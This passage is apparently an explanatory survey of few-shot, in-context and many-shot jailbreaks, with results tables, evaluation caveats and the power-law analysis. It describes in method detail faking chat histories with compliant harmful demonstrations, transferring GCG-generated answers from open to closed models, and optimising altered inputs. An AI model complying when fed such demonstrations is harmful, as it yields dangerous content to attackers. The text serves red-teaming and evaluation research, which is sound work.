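# Few-shot and in-context attacks on language models, and the reuse of successful attacks

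## Zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and the two places where examples help an attack

A language model is a program that reads text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. It writes by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers train the models behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, like those for help building a weapon. Few-shot and in-context attacks get around that training without changing the model. The attacker puts worked examples into text that a model will read, and these change what the model writes next. Researchers call a technique that gets past a model's refusals a jailbreak, and they call the deliberate search for such failures red teaming. Some attacks use two models, one that writes the attacks and one that is their target, and examples can help in the prompt of either.

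### Prompts, context windows and chat histories

A prompt is the text a model receives. Developers measure prompts in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window limits a prompt's length. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself. The page compares the window to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used to train the model. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Anthropic's current models have windows of 200,000 or 1 million tokens.

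A chat takes up a growing share of that space, because by default the model keeps nothing between messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the developer's software usually sends the whole conversation again with each request, as a list of messages labelled "user" or "assistant". This list is the chat history. It can include assistant messages that Claude didn't write, and the documentation's sample code contains a greeting that a programmer wrote for the model. Developers can use such messages to show the model the style of answer they want. But a model can also receive a made-up conversation in which an "assistant" answered requests that the real one would have declined.

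For Claude models after the 4.5 generation, the programming interface now returns an error if the message list ends with a half-written assistant message for the model to continue, but it still accepts invented messages earlier in the list. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the research paper behind Anthropic's blog post, that the consumer products ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert a false history, so the basic form of their attack required access to the programming interface.

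### In-context learning

The standard vocabulary comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They used "in-context learning" for a model's adaptation to material in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples:

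`Translate English to French: cheese =>`

A few-shot prompt adds some solved cases before the open one:

`Translate English to French: bread => pain, milk => lait, apple => pomme, cheese =>`

Each solved case is a demonstration, or shot. The three in this prompt restate the task and also show that the answer should be a single lower-case word with no article or commentary, which the instruction didn't specify. With $k$ demonstrations that pair inputs $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the prompt is the sequence $[x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{new}}]$ and the model supplies $y_{\text{new}}$.

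On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. Across most tasks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results was often wider in larger models. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fitted in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. In research on attacks, "few-shot" more often means roughly 1 to 20 demonstrations, and "many-shot" means dozens to hundreds.

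It is unclear whether a model learns anything new from in-context learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 picked up new tasks from the demonstrations or recognised patterns it had met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from the first, general phase of training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, notes that practitioners often use the term when a model only appears to be learning a new task. The difference matters for attacks because, if demonstrations mostly activate existing knowledge, a harmful demonstration teaches the model little and instead makes an answer that safety training had suppressed more likely.

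### How safety training produces refusals

Refusals usually come from two stages of training. In one, supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make good answers to a set of example prompts more probable. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that if such pairs make up about 5% of the training data, the model responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

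In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the scoring. Its earlier models learned to answer in full or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This approach was brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material, then refused a more bluntly worded request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead multiplied two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well the answer follows the safety policy and one for how helpful it is. A fully unsafe answer therefore gets zero however helpful it is, while a cautious partial answer can still get a good reward.

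Both stages adjust the probabilities of possible continuations. After training, a refusal is by far the most likely continuation of a request that resembles the harmful ones in the training set, but other continuations keep some probability. The rest of the prompt also affects these probabilities, so demonstrations can make a refusal less likely.

### The target, the red-team model and the judge

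*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated test in which a red-team model writes prompts, a target model replies, and a judge decides whether each reply is harmful. The target is the model being tested for undesired outputs, in this case a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The judge can be a trained classifier, as it mostly was in this paper, a person, or a simple rule such as a search for social security numbers.

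Examples can enter this arrangement at two points. One is the target's own prompt. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the In-Context Attack. Each example is a harmful demonstration, which pairs a request the target should refuse with an answer that complies. The attacker places several of these before the request they want answered, in the same sequence as the translation pairs above, and sends everything to the target. This doesn't require a red-team model. Anil and colleagues did use a second model, one without harmlessness training, to write their demonstrations, but they did so to save labour, and the demonstrations still went into the target's prompt.

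Perez and colleagues put their examples in the red-team model's prompt. The examples were test questions from an earlier round, without answers, and questions that had drawn a harmful reply were more likely to be chosen. The red-team model used a handful of them to write a similar new question. The target received only the new question, not the examples.

Researchers describe both methods as few-shot, but they rely on in-context learning in different models. Harmful demonstrations in the target's prompt use the target's own in-context learning against its safety training. When successful questions are given to the red-team model instead, that model uses in-context learning to imitate them. If the target then fails, it fails on a single question that some user might have asked anyway. A filter on the target's input could notice a long run of harmful dialogues, but it would see no sign that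 a single question from the red-team model was based on earlier successes.

Some automated attackers store what they have learned outside the prompt. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI system that attacks the company's own models and adjusts each attempt according to the response. OpenAI trained it by self-play reinforcement learning, so what it learned in training is stored in its weights rather than as examples in a prompt.

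### Three ways to measure success

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to a target. The target refuses 120 and answers 80, and the judge finds that 30 of the answers contain harmful material.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts whose output the judge counts as a success for the attacker, here 30 out of 200, or 15%. The compliance rate counts everything short of a refusal. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, define it as one minus the number of refusals divided by the number of requests, which gives $1 - 120/200$, or 40%. The 50 answers that were neither refusals nor successes might be vague, wrong or harmlessly general. Training like GPT-5's should widen the gap between the two rates, since it encourages partial answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. Papers do not always distinguish the two rates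 in their labels. Anil and colleagues plot a "% of harmful responses", but they used a refusal classifier to determine which responses counted.

An attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, ten tries produce at least one success about 65% of the time, and a study that counts the best of ten will report a much higher figure for the same target. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this one of their main reasons for distrusting comparisons between published rates. (They call the single-try figure a "one-shot" rate; the word has nothing to do with demonstrations there.)

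Reported success rates also depend on the judge that decides which responses count as successes. Early studies often looked for stock refusal phrases and counted every response without one as a success, including many useless responses. Wei and colleagues checked such a rule against a trained classifier on one of their two test sets and had people settle the conflicts. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published judges on the same human-labelled responses. On a set of 330 responses with the refusals removed, the judge from the JailbreakBench test suite agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successes were successes according to the labels. The best of the six, JADES, splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It reached 95.2% agreement on that set and 92.3%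 on a second one. The second set came from the team that built JADES, but the first did not, so its lead is probably real. JADES still marked 5.8% of the failed attempts in the second set as successes, so on similar responses it would report a success rate of nearly 6% for an attack that never works.

Negative log-likelihood avoids the judge altogether. The tester picks a particular harmful answer in advance and reads off the probability that the model assigns to it. For demonstrations $(q_1, a_1), \dots, (q_n, a_n)$, a final request $q^*$ and a chosen answer $a^*$, Anil and colleagues compute

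$$\text{NLL} = -\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*)$$

and average it over many requests and sets of demonstrations. Lower values mean that the harmful answer is more likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An attack that moves a model from the first figure to the second has made the answer ten times as likely, and a tester who merely samples replies could easily miss it: in 100 samples at the higher probability, the answer fails to appear at all about 37% of the time.

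Anil and colleagues relied on the measure to track how attacks grow stronger with the number of demonstrations because of this sensitivity to rare events. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which Google DeepMind's models did not provide, so the paper's comparison between developers leaves those models out. The measure also covers only one chosen answer. A model might become more likely to give that answer while still refusing nearly every time, or it might comply in quite different words.

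### Why developers attack their own models

Perez and colleagues open with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers before the company withdrew it. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse and missed this one. Red teaming is meant to find such failures before release, but people alone cannot write enough test prompts to do it well. Perez and colleagues also used the failures they found to identify training examples to remove, phrases to block and changes to make to the chatbot's standing instructions. If testers find no failures, that is evidence only about the kinds of prompt they tried.

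Publishing an attack also makes it available to attackers. Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing many-shot jailbreaking. The attack was so simple that others would probably find it soon, and wider knowledge might speed up a fix. The company also judged that models could not yet cause catastrophic harm, so it was better to work on the problem in 2024 than later. Anthropic had briefed other developers in advance and put some defences in place.

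### From 2020 to 2024

In 2020, Brown and colleagues showed that a large model could take on a task from a few demonstrations in its prompt. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues applied this to the attacker's side with stochastic few-shot generation, in which the red-team model writes new test prompts from randomly drawn earlier ones. Wei and colleagues moved the examples into the target's prompt with the In-Context Attack of October 2023. The smaller open models they tested had context windows of 4,096 tokens, which had room for only 10 or 15 harmful demonstrations. By April 2024, when Anil and colleagues published many-shot jailbreaking, windows had grown enough for them to use hundreds.

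## A few harmful demonstrations in the target's prompt

The In-Context Attack needs only one prompt, with a few harmful demonstrations placed before the target request. As Wei and colleagues describe it, the attacker can write the demonstration requests or take them from a public test set. The attacker can also write the answers by hand or get them by attacking a different model.

Wei and colleagues drew 20 requests at random from AdvBench, a public list of about 500 harmful requests. They got the answers by attacking Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply. GCG needs the model's weights and hundreds of passes through the model for each request. But the attacker does this work only once, on a model whose weights are public, and can then use the demonstrations on a closed model such as GPT-4.

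An attacker can reuse one set of demonstrations for different requests by changing only the last request in the prompt, because the demonstrations don't have to be related to it. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, such as one for translation, every pair shows the same task. Harmful demonstrations can cover quite different subjects, as long as the assistant complies in each.

The AdvBench results are weaker evidence for this than they look. AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) avoided by using a subset of 50 requests. Twenty requests drawn at random from the full list will sometimes include a near-copy of the one under test. Wei and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, should be less affected.

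### Results on models from 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, then on HarmBench. A dash means the demonstrations did not fit in the model's context window.

| Demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2-7B | QWen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% / 19% | 0% / 3% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 11% |
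| 1 | 8% / 24% | 0% / 19% | 1% / 10% | 0% / 11% |
| 5 | 45% / 59% | 12% / 38% | 43% / 43% | 1% / 12% |
| 10 | 87% / 60% | 58% / 50% | 50% / 46% | 46% / 32% |
| 15 | 89% / 62% | – | 55% / 53% | 79% / 55% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% / 65% |

Five demonstrations had little effect on GPT-4, but five more raised the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 1% to 46%. With Vicuna on HarmBench, the first five demonstrations produced almost all of the increase, and the next ten added only 3 points. "Few-shot" results for two models can therefore differ a great deal because the tester chose five demonstrations or ten. GPT-4's late rise fits a theorem in the same paper, in which the number of demonstrations that suffices is larger for models that start with a smaller tendency towards harmful text.

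At ten demonstrations, GPT-4 was the most resistant of the four models on both sets of requests. It looks less safe than Llama 2 at the bottom of the table partly because its context window had room for twice as many demonstrations.

Wei and colleagues also compared the attack with automated methods that search for an effective prompt. On HarmBench, it succeeded against GPT-4 65% of the time, while the best of those methods succeeded 43% of the time. Across five open models it averaged 59.8%, about the same as GCG's 58.8%. They took the figures for the other methods from HarmBench's published results and gave their own attack as many demonstrations as would fit in each model's context window. The results suggest that a method needing few resources could match more demanding ones on these models, but the comparison didn't test the methods with equal resources.

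### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 in 2026

Much newer models also gave more harmful answers as demonstrations accumulated in a study by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They tested seven multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, using attacks in text, in images and in both together. These are the success rates for text attacks on three of the models, averaged over five runs:

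| Demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |

Attacks through images gave a similar increase, from 15.8% to 52.2% on GPT-5.4. Spreading the demonstrations over several turns of conversation made little difference. With text on GPT-5.4, eight demonstrations gave 34.5% over several turns and 35.7% in a single turn.

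The attacks in these figures still seem to work well on recent models, but they relied on more than demonstrations. According to the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues also used an optimisation program to alter the inputs so that they would be more likely to draw a harmful answer. For the closed models, they tuned the alterations on an open model, MiniGPT-4, and then reused them. They altered the final request as well as the demonstrations, so the first row of the table measures an attack with altered requests and no demonstrations, rather than a zero-shot baseline in the usual sense.

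The paper reports no results for unaltered requests, so readers cannot subtract the effect of the alterations. One experiment gives a rough idea of their importance. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at eight and varied the permitted strength of the alterations. Halving the standard strength for text lowered GPT-5.4's rate by only 1 point, to 34.6%. Doubling the standard strength raised the rate to 46.5%, almost exactly the same as adding four demonstrations at the standard strength. Quadrupling it raised the rate to 51.6%. Gemini 3.5 followed the same pattern, rising from 37.6% at the weakest setting to 54.2% at the strongest.

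The alterations therefore account for an unknown part of every figure in the table. The increase from one row to the next is better evidence for the effect of demonstrations, because the strength of the alterations stayed the same. But each extra demonstration also added more altered text, so the two effects are still not fully separate.

There is also a direct reason to doubt that plain demonstrations would work as well. In a control condition of *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave no harmful answers in 50 trials with ordinary question-and-answer demonstrations, and none to bare requests. Zhang and colleagues found a 29.2% success rate with four altered demonstrations, and luck could not explain the gap if the two sets of requests were equally difficult. Differences in the requests and the judges may contribute, but the alterations probably explain much of it. How GPT-5.4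 would respond to a dozen plain demonstrations remains unclear.

### How the judge changes the result

The choice of judge can change a few-shot result as much as the demonstrations do. Wei and colleagues searched the AdvBench replies for refusal phrases, and their list included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also single words such as "illegal" and "never". Such a search counts a useless reply as a successful attack if it contains no listed phrase, and counts a fully harmful answer as a refusal if it mentions that something is illegal.

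The trained classifier that Wei and colleagues used as a second check came from HarmBench, and it was their only judge on HarmBench itself. Mu later found that this classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of 400 responses. That level of agreement is high enough to detect a rise from 0% to 81%, but too low to confirm a difference of a few points between two attacks.

The retest by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much can depend on this choice. They put 20 harmful demonstrations before each of their 50 AdvBench requests, collected one reply per request, and applied three judges. One searched for refusal phrases. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the scoring instructions of a benchmark called StrongREJECT. Those instructions give a refusal zero and rate any other reply from 1 to 5 for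 how specific it is ($s$) and how convincing it is ($c$). With $r = 1$ for a refusal and $r = 0$ otherwise, the score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

and Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. A reply rated 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5 and fails, so a success needs two ratings that add up to at least 7.

On Vicuna, the In-Context Attack's success rate was 40% as judged by the phrase search, 4% by the classifier and 44% by Qwen3-30B. Without demonstrations, the rates were 30%, 4% and 24%. The attack therefore added 10, 0 or 20 points, depending on the judge. The largest gain was only ten requests in a single run, and nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's judgments in this setting against human labels.

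Searching for refusal phrases can be far more misleading for other attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the success rate was 96% by phrase search and 2.7% by Qwen3-30B's judgments. They then read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, then the expected reported rate is

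$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, its measured rates can be 60% for one and 46% for the other.

The same thing could happen when a tester compares prompts with and without demonstrations. Without them, a well-trained model mostly refuses plainly, and those replies are easy to judge. With ten demonstrations, it might imitate their cooperative opening and then produce nothing useful. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes without demonstrations and 20% with them. The reported success rate would rise from 2% to 20% even if the model never produced a harmful answer. The tester would therefore have to check the judge separately on replies to each kind of prompt.

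### Why zero-shot baselines differ

Before any attack, Vicuna's success rate was 1% on AdvBench and 19% on HarmBench. Some of this difference comes from the requests. HarmBench includes requests about copyright and requests with supporting context, which chat models may be less well trained to refuse than blunt requests for help with a crime. The judging also differed, because people reviewed disputed replies only for AdvBench. The baseline also varies within AdvBench. Nguyen and colleagues found 24% for Vicuna, using Qwen3-30B as the judge, a smaller set of requests and their own settings for generating replies.

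A high baseline can also mean that the requests aren't very harmful, because answers to them still count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, which had reported baselines from 31% for Llama 2-7B to 52% for Vicuna. One of the supposedly harmful requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly required an answer that would break OpenAI's rules.

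A similar question applies to the 2026 multimodal study, whose requests cover 13 categories, including legal advice, financial advice and health consultation, where a harmless answer and a prohibited one can look alike. The effect may be small, however. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B eight demonstrations, the attack success rate was 54.7% on AdvBench and 53.1% on their main set.

The baseline matters because the demonstrations can explain only the increase above it. Ten demonstrations raised Vicuna's rate by 86 points on AdvBench, to 87%, and by 41 points on HarmBench, to 60%. Comparing only the final rates would understate the difference between the two results.

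### The number of attempts and the size of the window

A model that refuses once may answer if the user asks again, because chat systems usually pick each word with some randomness. Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 requests to Llama 2 with no demonstrations or other changes. With one reply per request, none of the three judges found a success. They then collected 100 replies per request and counted a request as a success if at least one reply was harmful. The success rate was 50% when judged by Qwen3-30B and 42% in a rough check by hand. Both figures are close to the 50% and 58% that Wei and colleagues reported for Llama 2 with ten demonstrations.

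Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar result when they collected 50 replies from Llama 2 to each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, using a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply appeared harmful. The best specialised attack in the original comparison had reached 88%, according to a slightly different judge. An attack that gets many attempts may therefore succeed mostly because of repetition.

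More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, then with 50 replies per request it will report at least one success for 39.5% of requests, even if every reply failed.

A small context window can distort results in the opposite direction by hiding an effect. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, 4,096-token windows were too small for 20 demonstrations, and Llama 2's very long system prompt left it less room than Vicuna had. Nguyen and colleagues used 20 demonstrations but set both models' windows to 2,048 tokens, so demonstrations as long as those in the earlier tests could not all have fit.

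This may be why the retest by Nguyen and colleagues found no effect on Llama 2. The success rate was 0% under all three judges, whereas the original experiment reached 58% with half as many demonstrations. The retest is therefore weak evidence that the attack fails on Llama 2, and Nguyen and colleagues say they did not set out to reproduce the original scores. They also found almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, where the highest success rate was 2%. Better safety training may explain that result, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

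### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure the effect of the demonstrations, a tester has to keep the requests, the judge, the number of attempts and the length of the prompt the same. The requests should be ones that a model ought to refuse, and none should be a near-copy of a demonstration. Recording the result for each request also helps, because the total doesn't show which ones the model would have answered without the demonstrations.

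Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged request as many times as the attack is tried. If an attack is allowed five replies per request, the tester should also send the unchanged request five times, and report the result for a single try as well. In their own experiments on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that uses a fictional story by 32 points, but lost to it by 50 points after they changed the number and arrangement of the attempts.

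The table from Wei and colleagues meets most of these conditions within a single column. The benchmark and judging procedure stay the same, and the target replies to a single prompt each time. People reviewed the disputed replies, so judge error is unlikely to explain GPT-4's rise from 0% to 81%. Comparisons across columns are less reliable, as are comparisons with the 2026 results, which come from different requests, a different judge (GPT-5) and altered inputs.

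Prompt length is harder to control for, because every demonstration makes the prompt longer, and a long prompt might weaken refusals whatever it contains. The natural check is to replace harmful demonstrations with the same number of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by keeping the total at eight and varying how many were harmful. On GPT-5.4, text attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time with two harmful demonstrations and 35.7% of the time with eight. The rate with two was barely above the 10.8% measured with no demonstrations, so the longer prompt alone seems to have had little effect.

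## Hundreds of demonstrations and the power law

Wei and colleagues could fit only 20 harmful demonstrations in GPT-4's context window, and the attack's success rate on HarmBench was still rising at that point. Many-shot jailbreaking is the same method with a much longer prompt. Anil and colleagues used up to 256 demonstrations, in prompts that reached nearly 70,000 tokens, and found that a power law describes how the effect grows.

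The researchers shuffled the demonstrations and formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023.

### Three kinds of test on Claude 2.0

One test used dangerous requests. The model that wrote the demonstrations also wrote about 10,000 such requests in four categories, based on developers' usage policies. The researchers read 200 from each category to check that a direct answer would be harmful. Another test used yes-or-no questions that reveal a personality trait such as psychopathy or narcissism, and the demonstrations always gave the answer that fits the trait. In a third test, the assistant in the demonstrations answered harmless questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, with insults.

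For the dangerous requests, Claude 2.0 gave these shares of harmful responses:

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
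| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The unrounded figures are all multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 prompts. With eight demonstrations or fewer, Claude 2.0 gave at most three harmful responses per 256 prompts in any category. At 205 demonstrations, the rate of harmful responses was still rising steeply in every category except discrimination.

The researchers used Claude 2.0 itself as the judge, prompting it with about 12 labelled examples to tell refusals from potentially harmful responses. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses. The near-zero rates at the top of the table suggest that it rarely misclassified plain refusals as harmful, though cooperative-sounding replies to longer attacks might have been harder to classify.

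Anil and colleagues write that the attack on Claude 2.0 failed completely with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. The failure at 5 fits the results for dangerous requests but is hard to reconcile with those for insults, where the success rate passed 50% at about 8 demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, later built a test from the same insults and found that a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, replied inappropriately 42% of the time with only four demonstrations. Insults may have needed so few demonstrations because a harmless question contains nothing that would normally lead to a refusal.

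"Consistently" is also more accurate for some tests than for others. Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than 90% of the time with 256 demonstrations, and its answers to the personality questions matched the trait almost every time with more than 128. On the dangerous requests, which matter most for safety, the longest attack in the table still failed between 27% and 61% of the time.

### Other developers' models and HarmBench

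Anil and colleagues compared five models on the psychopathy questions: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough for all of them to adopt the behaviour. The questions are short, so more of them fit in Llama 2's small context window.

This comparison shows that the effect was not specific to one developer's training. But the behaviour is mild. Answering "yes" to a question about manipulating people does not help anyone manipulate them, and random answers would match the trait about half the time. The study's evidence on dangerous requests comes only from Claude 2.0.

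Other members of the team repeated the attack on HarmBench with their own code and slightly different methods. They used the benchmark's 200 standard requests and took their demonstrations from other models' answers in HarmBench's published results. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of requests. The best earlier attack on that model in HarmBench's results had succeeded on 2%, and plain requests had never succeeded.

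The two figures come from different judges, since the team used GPT-4 instead of HarmBench's own classifier. This probably didn't favour the new attack, because the judges agreed on 91% of about 200,000 labelled samples, and in 77% of the disagreements, HarmBench's classifier marked the response as harmful and GPT-4 didn't. The team also thought their 31% might be too low, because the categories with the lowest success rates had the fewest demonstrations in the prompt.

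Anil and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training stops the attack in short prompts but not in long ones. Claude 2.0 fits that description, but in tests by Wei and colleagues, attacks with only ten demonstrations succeeded against GPT-4 46% of the time on AdvBench.

### The formula

To measure how the effect grows, Anil and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the harmful answer is more likely. They found that with $n$ demonstrations its average follows a power law:

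$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets the starting level. With one demonstration, $n^{-\alpha}$ equals 1 and the formula gives $C + K$, so a large $C$ means the harmful answer starts out very unlikely.

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the speed of in-context learning. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the first term by $2^{-\alpha}$, which reduces it by about 29% if $\alpha$ is 0.5 but only about 7% if $\alpha$ is 0.1.

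The curve approaches $K$ as $n$ grows. The probability of the harmful answer approaches 100% if $K$ is zero, but if $K$ is positive it can never exceed $e^{-K}$, however long the prompt.

When $K = 0$, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log(\text{NLL}) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

which is the equation of a straight line. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the line has a height of $\log C$ at one demonstration and falls with slope $-\alpha$. A positive $K$ bends the line, which flattens out as it approaches its lower limit. A researcher can therefore see from the plot whether more demonstrations are still helping at the same rate. On the psychopathy questions, all five models settled into a straight line once there were enough demonstrations.

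The measurements take little compute because a language model calculates the probability of each token from the text before it. A single pass over a prompt with 100 demonstrations therefore also gives the probability of the second answer after one demonstration, of the third after two, and so on. The researchers averaged these values over many shuffled prompts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a question has a one-word harmful answer and a model follows the power law with $\alpha = 0.5$. The table shows the answer's negative log-likelihood, with its probability in brackets, for three sets of parameters.

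| Demonstrations | $C = 8$, $K = 0$ | $C = 16$, $K = 0$ | $C = 8$, $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 (0.03%) | 16.0 (0.00001%) | 9.0 (0.01%) |
| 4 | 4.0 (1.8%) | 8.0 (0.03%) | 5.0 (0.7%) |
| 16 | 2.0 (14%) | 4.0 (1.8%) | 3.0 (5%) |
| 64 | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) | 2.0 (14%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1.0 (37%) | 1.5 (22%) |

With $C = 8$ and $K = 0$, the attacker needs 64 demonstrations to reach a probability of 37%. Doubling $C$ to 16 raises that to 256, four times as many. To see why, set the negative log-likelihood to some target level $L$ and solve for $n$:

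$$C n^{-\alpha} = L \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Doubling $C$ multiplies the required $n$ by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 16 when $\alpha$ is 0.25 and 1,024 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. A defence that raises $C$ can therefore put the attack out of reach of a model with a short context window, especially if $\alpha$ is small, but a long enough prompt still works. If the defence instead raises $K$ to 1, the probability never exceeds 37%, however long the prompt is.

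The example also shows how log-probabilities can reveal a trend before any attack succeeds. In the column with $C = 8$ and $K = 0$, a second demonstration lowers the negative log-likelihood from 8.0 to 5.7, which raises the probability about tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.35%. A tester who only sampled replies could easily miss this change. A tester with access to the probabilities could use the two values to calculate $\alpha$ and predict that 64 demonstrations would raise the probability to 37%. In practice, researchers fit the line through many points because two noisy measurements can easily mislead them.

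The real data show the same pattern. In the table of dangerous requests, the success rates barely change between one and eight demonstrations, yet the negative log-likelihood in all four categories follows a power law from 1 to 64 demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues offer a related hypothesis for why Llama 2 sometimes answered when they sent the same request 100 times. Safety training may leave harmful answers with a low probability that only repeated sampling reveals.

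### From the formula to a success rate

For a yes-or-no question, the negative log-likelihood translates fairly directly into a success rate, because there is only one harmful answer. A long harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the likelihood of one wording doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. Anil and colleagues summed the values for every token in the answer, and the totals for the dangerous requests were in the hundreds. A total of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in $10^{174}$, so the model would almost never produce that exact text. Yet with 64 demonstrations, it gave harmful answers in other words to about a third of the requests in three of the four categories.

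To forecast when an attack will start to work on dangerous requests, a tester would therefore also need to sample replies to find the negative log-likelihood at which the attack visibly succeeds. That level might differ between sets of requests, because longer answers have higher total negative log-likelihoods.

The formula has a gap at the other end as well. With no demonstrations, $n^{-\alpha}$ is infinite when $\alpha$ is positive, so the law says nothing about the zero-shot case. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues try a version that avoids this:

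$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

The new parameter $n_c$ sets roughly how many demonstrations are needed before the decline is noticeable. This bounded power law equals $C + K$ when $n$ is zero and behaves like the simpler law when $n$ is large. It fit the psychopathy results better when there were few demonstrations, although the researchers note that the extra parameter alone might explain the improvement.

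### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve

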